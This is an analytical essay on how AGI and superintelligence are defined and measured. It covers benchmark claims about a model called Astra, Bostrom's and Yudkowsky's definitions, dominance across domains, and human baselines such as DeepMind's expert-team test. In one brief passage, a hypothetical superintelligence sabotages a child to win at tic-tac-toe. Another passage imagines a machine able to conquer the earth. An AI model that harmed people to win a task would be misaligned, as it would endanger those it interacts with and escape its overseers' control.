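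ARC Prize nevertheless said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS) article *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS that the puzzles measure how efficiently a system adapts, which is only one part of intelligence. He thought the G in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

The results on practical work were more mixed. OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 57.9% on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These tests have no pass mark for AGI, and the share of tasks a system solves doesn't show what percentage of people it outperforms. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where almost any adult would score zero, so a low percentage on one test can be closer to human level than a high percentage on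 another.

Reliability was another weakness. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Few employers would be happy with even 80%. Huxiu also reports that Astra invented its own notation to keep track of unfamiliar environments, but then discarded it and couldn't build on it in later tasks.

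Astra had no direct results on some of the tests. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to produce something its designers can't explain. Astra couldn't take Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, because it has no body. The society also cautioned against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of these claims, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it.

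The four criteria give different answers on this evidence.

| Criterion | Evidence on Astra | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 41% to 73% on three tests of computer work; reliable only on short jobs | Not shown |
| Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues) | Far above this in mathematics; no test covers most cognitive tasks | Unknown |
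| Full marks for ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Did not carry over what it worked out from one task to the next | No |
| Learns new tasks faster than people (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Yes, for those puzzles |

Later assessments still differed. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, 17 September), Musser interviewed several veterans of the field. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself and lacked a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He considers generality separate from level of ability, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow, and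 the first language models could be general even though they were barely articulate.

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accepted the claim that AGI has arrived, but by its own standard. Its "competent AGI" has to work effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision. This is a strange use of the word "general", which was added to the name to exclude systems that work in only one domain.

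### Where the verdicts part

Some of the disagreement is about which human to use as the standard. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten tasks and treated success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Some are fairly ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film, but three are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. To pass eight, a system must manage at least one of those three, which almost no human could do. A system could therefore fail this test and still match an ordinary person at everything.

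People also disagree about whether the way a system learned should count. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human and would have read far less, so a model that needs the entire internet doesn't qualify. Four academics who believe that AGI is already here replied to this kind of objection that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their reply along with several criticisms.

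The comparison works for a game whose rules stay the same. Someone hiring a chess teacher has no reason to care how long the teacher's training took. But an employee will meet problems that nobody prepared her for, so it matters a great deal whether she needs three examples or three million to learn. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are interesting because they show a model learning quickly in unfamiliar surroundings, even though its original training was very inefficient.

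Two papers also object to averaging the ten ability scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. Its speed adds 9 points to its AGI score, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an average lets exceptional performance in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Using the lowest of the ten scores, or multiplying them together, would drop GPT-5 from 57% to zero.

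Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and say that a system that scored 90% overall but had no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

Human amnesia is a useful test of the weakest-ability rule. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new lasting memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. The weakest-ability rule would put his general intelligence close to zero, which seems wrong. Yet he needed care for the rest of his life and couldn't have held most jobs. It is therefore reasonable to treat missing memory as one deficit among others when judging whether a system is intelligent, but not when judging whether it can replace a worker.

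Huxiu argues that the lack of agreement is evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, because the arguments would stop if a system crossed the threshold. That would be a good argument if everyone had the same threshold in mind. But they don't, so some people could keep saying that AGI came years ago, and others that it requires consciousness, whatever the next system can do.

### The claim that AGI is already here

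The chess comparison comes from Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, and David Danks, of the University of Virginia. They made their case in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. They start from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and argue that any exact threshold is arbitrary. People recognise clear cases, such as human beings, without one.

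We judge whether other people understand things by their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think that fairness requires the same standard for machines. In the University of California's account of the comment, Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

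The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that behaviour can't settle the matter. A large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could do any task that works through a keyboard, and nobody would call the table intelligent. The table would be bigger than the visible universe, but Maudlin's point is about the meaning of the concept. He also rejects the charge of bias. When a person gives a good answer, part of our evidence is that we know a human brain produced it. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that somebody is making convincing imitations.

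This seems right about the word "intelligent". It matters less for definitions that deliberately leave aside how a system works, such as those of OpenAI and of Morris and colleagues, because a look-up table that could do an accountant's job would still put the accountant out of work.

Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the comment. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call it anthropocentric to object that language models have no bodies. They say that people would credit a disembodied alien on the radio with intelligence. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but says it wouldn't meet their definition if it lacked some of the core human abilities, and he counts motor control as one of these. Chen and colleagues can avoid the problem by saying that motor control isn't cognitive, as Morris and colleagues do, but then they have to justify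 their list of cognitive tasks.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, identifies another weak step in the comment, which moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. Agüera y Arcas's two dimensions help show why this step is weak. Chen and colleagues have a strong case that language models are general, in that they can attempt an open-ended range of tasks and do many of them well. But this doesn't show that the models match people at nearly everything or could take over most jobs, which is what many people mean by AGI.

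### A fuzzy cloud

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term AGI has stopped being useful. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at the centre. This vagueness didn't matter in the early 2000s, when AI systems filtered spam or read postcodes and anyone who spoke of AGI clearly meant something much broader and more capable. The best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so speakers and listeners can have entirely different things in mind.

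Her explanation is that AI developed unevenly. If machines had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, they would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and it would have mattered little which one was used. Astra fits this explanation well because it learns new puzzles better than most people but does not retain what it learns.

Toner accepts that fuzzy concepts can be useful, but she objects that people expect to know AGI when they see it, and that expectation has already failed. By the time she wrote in 2026, serious people had announced AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

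She recommends that people name the specific change they expect, such as AI that does all AI research by itself, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. These descriptions are an improvement, because two people who disagree about AGI could still agree on whether a company's research department has any humans left in it. She also suggests "AI that is as adaptable as humans", but this is no clearer than "AGI" and raises the same questions about which humans and which tasks. She is content with "superintelligence" as a term for AI far beyond today's. She considers it just as fuzzy as "AGI", but still distant enough to indicate a direction, as "AGI" once did.

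### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only up to AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to say it was still some way off.

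A clause like this needs a date for AGI's arrival. But in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably disagree about the month or even the year.

According to press reports that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, the two companies considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant can check profits, whereas no one can check whether a system meets a standard like "most cognitive tasks". But Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The words "can generate" are also open to dispute, since a company might claim that a system could earn the money long before it had done so.

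In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This took the decision away from OpenAI, which had the most to gain, but the experts would still have needed a definition of AGI, and the companies' announcement didn't include one. They have since dropped this arrangement. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced the AGI trigger in the contract. When a reporter at the Astra launch asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that AGI no longer had any connection with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.

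## Superintelligence as superiority in every domain

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the term "AGI" "not very useful" but keep "superintelligence" for systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". They object to "AGI" because AI develops so unevenly. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the r's in "strawberry", and AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. Since these abilities won't arrive together, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see no clear point at which AI becomes AGI.

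This is a little odd, because folding clothes is a task too. If a system that can't do it doesn't count as AGI, it's hard to see how it could count as superintelligent. Elsewhere the paper limits superintelligence to cognitive tasks, which excludes folding clothes, but anyone could limit AGI in the same way. Toner considers the two terms equally fuzzy. A better argument that superintelligence is the clearer concept depends on what the standard definition requires.

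### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

In his 2014 book, Bostrom "tentatively" defines a superintelligence as any intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes the passage along with his remark that the definition leaves open how the intellect works and whether it has conscious experiences. Bostrom's version from the 1990s also explicitly required scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills.

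The definition requires superiority across domains, not just in one. Bostrom calls a system that vastly outperforms people in one area a "domain-specific" superintelligence, and Erler and Müller give Deep Blue as an example. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for such systems, from pocket calculators to programs that predict how proteins fold. Without this requirement, the term "superintelligence" would apply to almost anything. AI Myths' *superintelligence is coming soon* points out that one could even call dogs superintelligent at catching drug smugglers.

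*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Bostrom's definitions of three forms of superintelligence from his book. A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, "but much faster". A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system "across many very general domains". A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

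*Superintelligence 5*, a guide to this chapter for an online reading group, compares the forms of superintelligence to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes. The forms suit different tasks. Someone who worked at ten times the normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one. A collective does best at work that its members can divide and do separately. Bostrom thinks that each form could eventually create the others, so in the long run they could all accomplish the same things.

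*Superintelligence 5* suggests that these are three ways intelligence can be better, rather than three kinds of thing. That reading helps because it's not obvious that all three satisfy the main definition. A copy of an average person that ran a thousand times faster would win any contest with a time limit. Without a time limit, it would only tie with the original, at least until it used its extra time to study. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) raises a simpler version of the puzzle: if two programs always behave identically but one is faster, is the faster one more intelligent?

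The collective form has a lower requirement, since "many very general domains" could be far fewer than virtually all domains. Bostrom's older paper excluded companies, but in his later classification they come closest to this form, according to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*. However, he reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any current group of people.

A quality superintelligence might also fail to meet the main definition. In the reading group's summary, it can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, but it needn't be better or faster at what they can do. A mind that could picture ten-dimensional shapes at a glance, but was no better than us at chess or diplomacy, would be extraordinary but wouldn't greatly exceed us in virtually all domains.

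*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing because an AGI could achieve all three forms of superintelligence. But being able to become superintelligent doesn't make an AGI superintelligent already, just as a medical student who can become a surgeon isn't one yet.

### Domains where nobody can win

Taken literally, superiority in every domain is impossible. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) reads Good's definition strictly, so that a machine is superintelligent if and only if it far surpasses every human in every intellectual domain. Tic-tac-toe is a small intellectual domain, and a careful eight-year-old can draw every game against any opponent, so no machine can far surpass her at it. The strict reading therefore rules out superintelligence, although the same paper describes superintelligence as almost surely possible.

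Bostrom's word "virtually" leaves room for such cases without identifying them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, handles them explicitly. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, distinguishes five levels of performance within a domain:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Optimal | Nothing could do better |
| Strongly superhuman | Beats every human by a significant margin |
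| Weakly superhuman | Usually beats every human, and always beats most of them |
| Par-human | Roughly equals most humans, with some strengths and weaknesses |
| Subhuman | Does worse than most humans |

By his definition, a superintelligence is either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. It meets this standard in tic-tac-toe by never losing, and in guessing the toss of a fair coin by being right half the time on average, since no intelligence can do better.

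This amendment works well when someone can determine the best possible performance. A computer can go through every game of tic-tac-toe, but nobody can do the same for medicine or even chess, and the limits on performance in most domains are unknown. People may already be close to perfect at some tasks, such as copying out a printed page. A machine that copied slightly better might be neither strongly superhuman nor optimal, but that would be a poor reason to deny that it was superintelligent. The sensible fix is to accept near-optimal performance as well. "Near-optimal" is vague, but this is no more of a problem than the vagueness of ordinary words like "tall".

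### Winning on every weighting

The main argument that superintelligence is a clear concept is that it doesn't require anyone to decide how much each domain counts. The table below gives invented scores for a person and three imaginary systems in three domains. The last two columns combine the scores, first with equal weights and then with 80% of the weight on social skills and 10% on each of the others.

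| | Mathematics | Programming | Social skills | Equal weights | 80% social skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System A | 90 | 90 | 20 | 66.7 | 34 |
| System B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 63 |
| System C | 99 | 99 | 45 | 81 | 55.8 |

System A outscores the person 66.7 to 50 when all domains count equally, but loses 34 to 50 when social skills dominate the total. It leads by 40 points in both mathematics and programming and trails by 30 in social skills, so the person comes out ahead once social skills carry more than about 57% of the weight. As in many arguments about AGI, someone hiring a programmer and someone hiring a counsellor could agree on every score in the table and still disagree about whether A is smarter than a human, because they weight the skills differently.

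System B wins on every weighting because it leads by at least 10 points in each domain, and any weighted average of those leads is also at least 10 points. A system that trails in even one domain loses when all the weight is on that domain. A system therefore wins on every possible weighting exactly when it leads in every domain, a condition called dominance.

Dominance doesn't depend on averaging. System B would also score higher on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's formula, which penalizes gross incompetence, and on any other formula that gives a higher total to whoever does better at everything. Establishing dominance requires knowing only who is ahead in each domain, not how many points of chess are worth a point of poetry. So even if intelligence has no single correct scale, every reasonable scale will rank a dominant system above the person.

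Other ways of defining superintelligence lack this advantage. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list one that requires an AI to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Applying it would require a scale that can measure both gaps. Another approach is to average performance over all possible problems. According to *Human ≠ AGI*, this gives the "somewhat controversial" result that modern AI is already smarter than any human, partly because a computer can run algorithms that no person could carry out. Under the dominance test, a single loss would disqualify an AI, even if it outperformed humans on a vast number of problems nobody cares about.

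*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) formally defines a superhuman AGI in terms of dominance: it outperforms people in at least one game and people outperform it in none, with a further condition about expert opinion. This requirement is very weak, since a machine that beat people at chess and exactly equalled them at everything else would meet it. Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" requires a large lead nearly everywhere.

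One objection is that this advantage comes from the word "every" rather than from "super". If AGI were defined as at least human level in every domain, that definition wouldn't need weights either. The 100-point standard of Hendrycks and colleagues already works roughly like this.

*From AGI to ASI* observes that current models are already superhuman in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. If a system counts as AGI only once its weakest ability reaches human level, its other abilities will probably be far above that level by then, and "AGI" will describe something close to a superintelligence. People who want the term to mean "about as capable as a person" have to let strengths make up for weaknesses, and then they have to decide how much weight each ability gets.

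Requiring a large lead also makes it clearer whether a system qualifies. Re-marking one test can change the result for a system that is only just level with people, but a system that is far ahead everywhere will stay ahead despite small changes to the tests and some changes to the choice of human baseline.

### "Virtually all domains of interest"

Bostrom's definition doesn't quite require dominance, because of the word "virtually", so it allows for a system like C, which is almost perfect at mathematics and programming but slightly worse than the person at social skills. C leads by 49 points in each of the first two domains and trails by 5 in the third. If *w* is the weight on social skills, the person wins only when 5*w* is greater than 49(1 − *w*), which means *w* must be above 49/54, or about 91%. Hardly anyone would put that much weight on a single domain, so most people would say that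 C is more intelligent than the person. Even this easy judgement depends on ruling out some weightings as unreasonable.

It is harder to decide whether a system is superintelligent when the exceptions matter more. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* illustrates the concept with a diagram of a hypothetical superintelligence that beats humans in all but three of 20 domains. Whether that is enough surely depends on which three are missing. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* describes a machine that far surpasses people at everything except fine cuisine. It could still cure cancer or conquer the earth, and few people would refuse to call it superintelligent over that exception. Many would hesitate if its one weakness were understanding what people want.

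Bostrom's wording has varied. His 1990s paper uses the phrase "practically every field". A passage on the website Edge refers to every "significant" cognitive domain, and AI Myths quotes a looser version from his book, "many very general cognitive domains". Goldfeder and colleagues define their alternative goal as exceeding humans at anything "important" that humans can do. Words like "significant" and "important" in effect give each domain a weight of one if it counts and zero if it doesn't.

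People will make that division differently depending on why they care. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument about AI risk, calls his definition "provocative but fuzzy". It notes that in one place he uses "domains" to mean "cognitive superpowers", the abilities that would speed up a machine's rise to superintelligence. Someone worried about this will care about hacking and AI research and ignore cooking, while someone who wants a domestic robot may do the opposite.

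Counting domains doesn't solve this problem. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sorts tasks into families, compares an AI with teams of human experts on each, and reports the share of families in which the AI has a statistically clear lead. Its top level, superintelligence, requires a lead in all of them. Relaxing that requirement to "virtually all", say 90%, would treat every family as equally important and make the result depend on how the tasks were sorted. System C leads in mathematics and programming, two domains out of three, so it scores 67%. If those two were each split into ten narrower domains and C led in all of them, it would score 20 out of 21, or 95%, and pass the 90% threshold without having improved at anything.

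### Where one domain ends and another begins

Whether a system has full dominance also depends on how the domains are divided. Suppose a system scores 90 in algebra and 30 in geometry, and a person scores 50 in both. If both subjects belong to a single domain, mathematics, and count equally, the system wins by 60 to 50. If they are separate domains, the person wins geometry, so the system doesn't have full dominance. Merging the subjects also requires choosing how to weight them, and the combined score doesn't show that choice.

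Narrower domains therefore make dominance harder, and narrow enough ones make it impossible. For example, almost everybody remembers their own childhood kitchen better than any stranger does. Requiring both sides to have the same information would exclude such cases. That requirement is reasonable, but it's another decision the definition leaves to whoever applies it.

Whether a superintelligence can beat a human in a domain can depend on how broadly the domain is defined. Yudkowsky gives the example of tic-tac-toe, in which a superintelligence can do no better than draw against a competent eight-year-old by making moves on the board. A superintelligence that badly wanted to win might sabotage the child, which would count as superior performance only if the domain included actions outside the board.

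Part of this problem can be solved mathematically, because a system that leads on every individual task also leads on every average of those tasks, and so in every domain formed by grouping them. Someone who wants to prove dominance should therefore test at the finest practical level.

New tasks can undo a claim of superiority in every domain, though. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises performance-based definitions of AGI because whoever makes the claim chooses the tasks and can widen or narrow the set afterwards. The same criticism applies to superintelligence. The best protection is probably to let sceptics choose the tasks. A single task that people do better would refute the claim, so if motivated critics kept failing to find one, the claim would be strong even without a complete list of domains.

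Dominance also assumes that people can agree on who is ahead within each domain. They can in chess, but *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* concedes that the meaning of "superhuman" is less clear in games that are not zero-sum, where one player's gain needn't be another's loss. One pay negotiator might win bigger raises while another is much less likely to end up with no deal, and which of them is better depends on how bad it is to have no deal. The paper therefore adds the condition that human experts must not judge the AGI's strategy below average in any game, which it admits is subjective.

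Moral reasoning is a harder case. Erler and Müller discuss a proposal for an AI moral adviser that would be better informed than any human expert and better at processing information. Researchers could test how much it knew and whether its arguments were valid, but they would have much more trouble showing that its verdicts were better, because moral philosophers disagree about what makes a verdict good. The "general wisdom" in Bostrom's early definition has the same problem. In domains like these, people disagree about what "superhuman" means, as they do about "healthy", and a large lead on an agreed test cannot settle the dispute.

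### More than one way to be superintelligent

Even a perfectly clear version of the definition would not single out one best mind. Imagine two more systems, one scoring 95 in mathematics, 80 in programming and 75 in social skills, and the other scoring 75, 80 and 95. Both dominate the person who scores 50 in everything, but neither dominates the other. Deciding which is more intelligent requires choosing how much weight to give each domain, a choice that was not needed to rank superintelligences above humans.

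The definition therefore covers every system far enough ahead of humans in enough domains. It sets a somewhat blurred lower boundary and no upper boundary. If one system is superintelligent, any system that beats it at everything is superintelligent too. A system that scored 99 in all three domains would beat both of the others. Whether one mind could do that with limited resources depends on facts about computation that the definition doesn't include.

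*From AGI to ASI* places AGI and superintelligence on a continuum and doesn't set exact thresholds, because what matters is a significant gap between them. It also describes an intermediate case, a system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks but never exceeds them, and calls this arguably a form of superintelligence. The dominance test helps explain why. Nobody is an expert in everything, so a system with expert ability in every domain would be at least as good as any particular person at everything, and much better at most things, without ever beating the best human at anything.

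### If machines stay uneven

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange", with even the most capable systems sometimes failing at seemingly obvious tasks. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who also calls machines with such uneven abilities "savants". If AI research only ever produces savants, no machine will surpass people in every domain, and the word "superintelligence" will apply to nothing.

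This objection is about whether superintelligence is likely, not what the word means. "Fluent in every living language" is a clear description, although nobody has ever fit it and probably nobody will. Native speakers could test a candidate and report where she fell short.

An uneven system can also surpass humans in every domain, as long as its weakest domain is above human level. System B's best and worst scores are 20 points apart, but even its worst is above the person's. It is hard to predict from the record so far whether AI will reach that point. Some weaknesses shrink quickly, as the one in on-the-spot reasoning did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while others, such as the lack of long-term memory storage, persist through years of progress in other areas.

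A system far ahead of people at everything except one important ability would become superintelligent, perhaps abruptly, when that ability improved. It would never have had a humanlike mix of strengths and weaknesses. Schneider similarly argues that AGI is not a necessary step on the way to superintelligence, if AGI is meant in the strict sense of a machine that behaves like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks.

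The objection has more force against using superintelligence as a warning sign. A savant could be dangerous long before any system surpassed people in every domain, and the machine that can't cook could even conquer the earth without strictly meeting Good's definition. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang keep the term, but they want policy to depend on AI's progress in sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. They don't suggest that governments should wait for a system that meets the definition.

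## Which humans, with which tools, and by what margin

A machine that is far ahead of "humans" might be ahead of an average person, the best expert alive or an entire research institute, and these are very different achievements. For example, if a machine solves 90 out of 100 hard problems in some field, while an average adult would solve 2 and each of the best experts would solve 40, the machine is far ahead of any individual. But if five of those experts work separately on every problem, and each has an independent 40% chance of solving any given problem, the chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Together they solve about 92 problems, slightly more than the machine.

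Real experts have read the same textbooks and tend to get stuck in the same places, so it would take more than five of them. But groups have a large advantage at any task where a right answer is easy to recognise once somebody has it.

Existing definitions use several of these baselines. *Keep the Future Human* calls a general system "human-competitive" if it works at the level of a typical professional, "expert-competitive" if it matches a human expert, and "superintelligence" if it goes beyond that. Bostrom's early definition compares a machine with the best human brains. *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a much higher standard, requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts at virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A system much better than every individual scientist but worse than a good institute would be superintelligent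 by Bostrom's early definition and not by DeepMind's.

One reason to compare AI with groups of people is that an AI can be a group too. The DeepMind report allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it would be odd to compare all of them with one person.

Eight billion people have never worked together on anything, and nearly all of them would hinder the work at most tasks, so humanity as a whole is not the highest baseline. The DeepMind report sensibly uses the best result that people recruited from the whole population could achieve, whether alone or in a group of the ideal size. That might mean one poet for a sonnet and several thousand people for a space telescope.

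### People who can build the machine

Testing people without any tools would make little sense, since a mathematician needs paper and a doctor needs a laboratory. But tools improve every year, so if a definition allows them, its threshold keeps rising. *From AGI to ASI* describes the extreme case, in which people may use any technology they can invent. They could then pass any test by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. No machine could outperform them, however powerful, because they could always build the same machine.

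The report addresses this by fixing the size of the human team, its deadline and its technology. A superintelligence must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and culture (such as education and textbooks) of 2010. Such a group is roughly the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The machine must also be at least about ten times faster. For example, 30,000 experts would put in 300,000 years of work, and the machine would have to do better within a year.

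Fixing the year keeps the threshold constant while the world changes, much like measuring economic growth in 2010 dollars. The report also says that this group couldn't get around the test by building a superintelligence first. That's plausible, but it's a guess about the history of technology. Between 2010 and 2020, real researchers went from weak image classifiers to GPT-3, a language model that could write passable essays, without being a perfectly coordinated team. If the experts may improve their computers as they work, they might get a good part of the way to modern AI. A simpler rule would forbid them to build learning machines.

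Nobody can run this contest, because nobody can assemble the group. Still, history gives a rough idea of what large research fields can do in a decade. A machine that cured most cancers within a year would clearly pass, and one that lost to a few dozen people would clearly fail. For anything in between, judges would have to guess how well the group would have done.

The report also considers an alternative it calls "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. This avoids the regress because, if the humans' best idea is to build a stronger AI, a system with nothing to learn from them could have had the same idea and carried it out itself.

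DeepMind's researchers chose the first definition anyway. They think human obsolescence sets a higher, perhaps much higher, threshold, because people who use AI well might still contribute long after AI had surpassed unaided experts. They also worry that the name "human obsolescence" is misleading, because even if people could add no useful thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things people find worthwhile.

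### Chess after Kasparov

The history of chess shows how far apart "better than every human" and "humans have nothing to add" can be. In 1966 programs couldn't do anything that a master couldn't. By 1986 they were still clearly weaker than masters but sometimes found surprising moves. In 1991 a program on a home computer could play about as well as a strong amateur, and just before 1996 the best programs played about as well as exceptional humans. By 2006 programs always beat human players.

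In "freestyle" or "centaur" chess, a human and a program play as a team. For years such teams beat programs that played alone, and they started to lose only around 2016. So for about a decade, programs could beat every human but still played better with human advice.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on a website about making advanced AI safe, calls a system that has passed the second point "efficient". An agent is efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. A superintelligence wouldn't know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but if you could predict that its estimate would be 10% too high, it could have noticed the same thing and corrected the estimate. The same holds for its plans, which would serve its own goals at least as well as any plan you could think of.

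The closest familiar example of efficiency is the price of heavily traded shares. The market is often wrong, but nobody can reliably predict 10% monthly moves in the S&P 500. Efficiency in one domain doesn't require ability in others, since a stock market can't design a nuclear reactor. Arbital calls a system "almost surely superintelligent" if it is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain.

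Companies fail this test. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, and sometimes many investors had known for years that keeping that person was a mistake. Chess programs may fail it too. Arbital is more cautious about chess than the 2016 date suggests, and allows that a human might sometimes find a better move than a modern program. A program won't make any mistake that an ordinary player can recognise, but a grandmaster with hours to think might recognise one. Efficiency therefore depends on the human baseline as much as superiority does.

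Efficiency doesn't require any lead. A perfect tic-tac-toe player is efficient, and so is a careful eight-year-old who draws with it. It also isn't clear that efficiency matters much in practice. A commenter on the Arbital page objected that neither danger nor economic value changes abruptly when a system becomes smarter than people in *every* way, and that this kind of superintelligence would be sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none of them. The objection is strong on danger, because one silly, predictable blind spot would make a machine inefficient without making it safe.

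According to the reply on the page, efficiency is useful for reasoning about very capable systems. If someone predicts that such a system will follow a certain plan, and you can easily think of a plan that would serve its goals better, the prediction is probably wrong. This is a good use for the concept, but it doesn't make efficiency a good point at which to issue a warning. Another commenter tried to prove that every superintelligence must be efficient, because it would be better than people at predicting its own errors and would correct any bias it knew about. But predicting its own errors is one domain, and a definition that requires superiority in "virtually all domains" doesn't guarantee it in that one.

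### Presidents, professionals and humanity

In a podcast interview in December 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that a system would be superintelligent if it could do better than any person, even one with AI help, at being president of the United States, running a major company or running a very large scientific laboratory. These jobs draw on many different abilities at once, so the definition doesn't need a list of domains. By including people with AI help, it also accounts for the most obvious change in what people can do.

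But the threshold depends on which AI the president can use. If she can use the system we are testing, she can follow its advice and do as well as it would. The system could then beat her only if she ignored good advice or slowed things down, as humans paired with chess programs eventually did. If she has to use a weaker system, the threshold depends on how much weaker it is. People also disagree about what makes a good president, at least as much as they disagree about what makes a person healthy, and no one can rerun a term of office with a different president. It is a little easier to judge how well someone runs a company.

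The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, bases the margin on the gap between the median professional and the best human at a task. A superintelligence must be ahead of the best human by twice that gap at virtually all cognitive tasks. Chess can illustrate this because a given difference in Elo rating always predicts the same share of points. If a typical professional is rated 2,500 and the world's best player 2,850, the gap is 350 and the threshold is 2,850 + 700 = 3,550. Against an opponent with that rating, the best player would expect to score fewer than two points in 100 games.

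Most tasks have no such scale, and the choice of scale can change the threshold. Suppose the median translator takes 60 minutes to translate a page and the best takes 20.

| How to measure the gap | Median professional | Best human | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per page | 60 | 20 | −60 (impossible) |
| Pages per hour | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Ratio of speeds | 1 | 3 times as fast | 27 times as fast |

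The last row treats "twice the gap" as applying the factor of three twice more. All three methods use the same facts about the same two translators, so the number makes the definition look more precise than it is. It is still useful for ruling out systems only slightly better than the best human.

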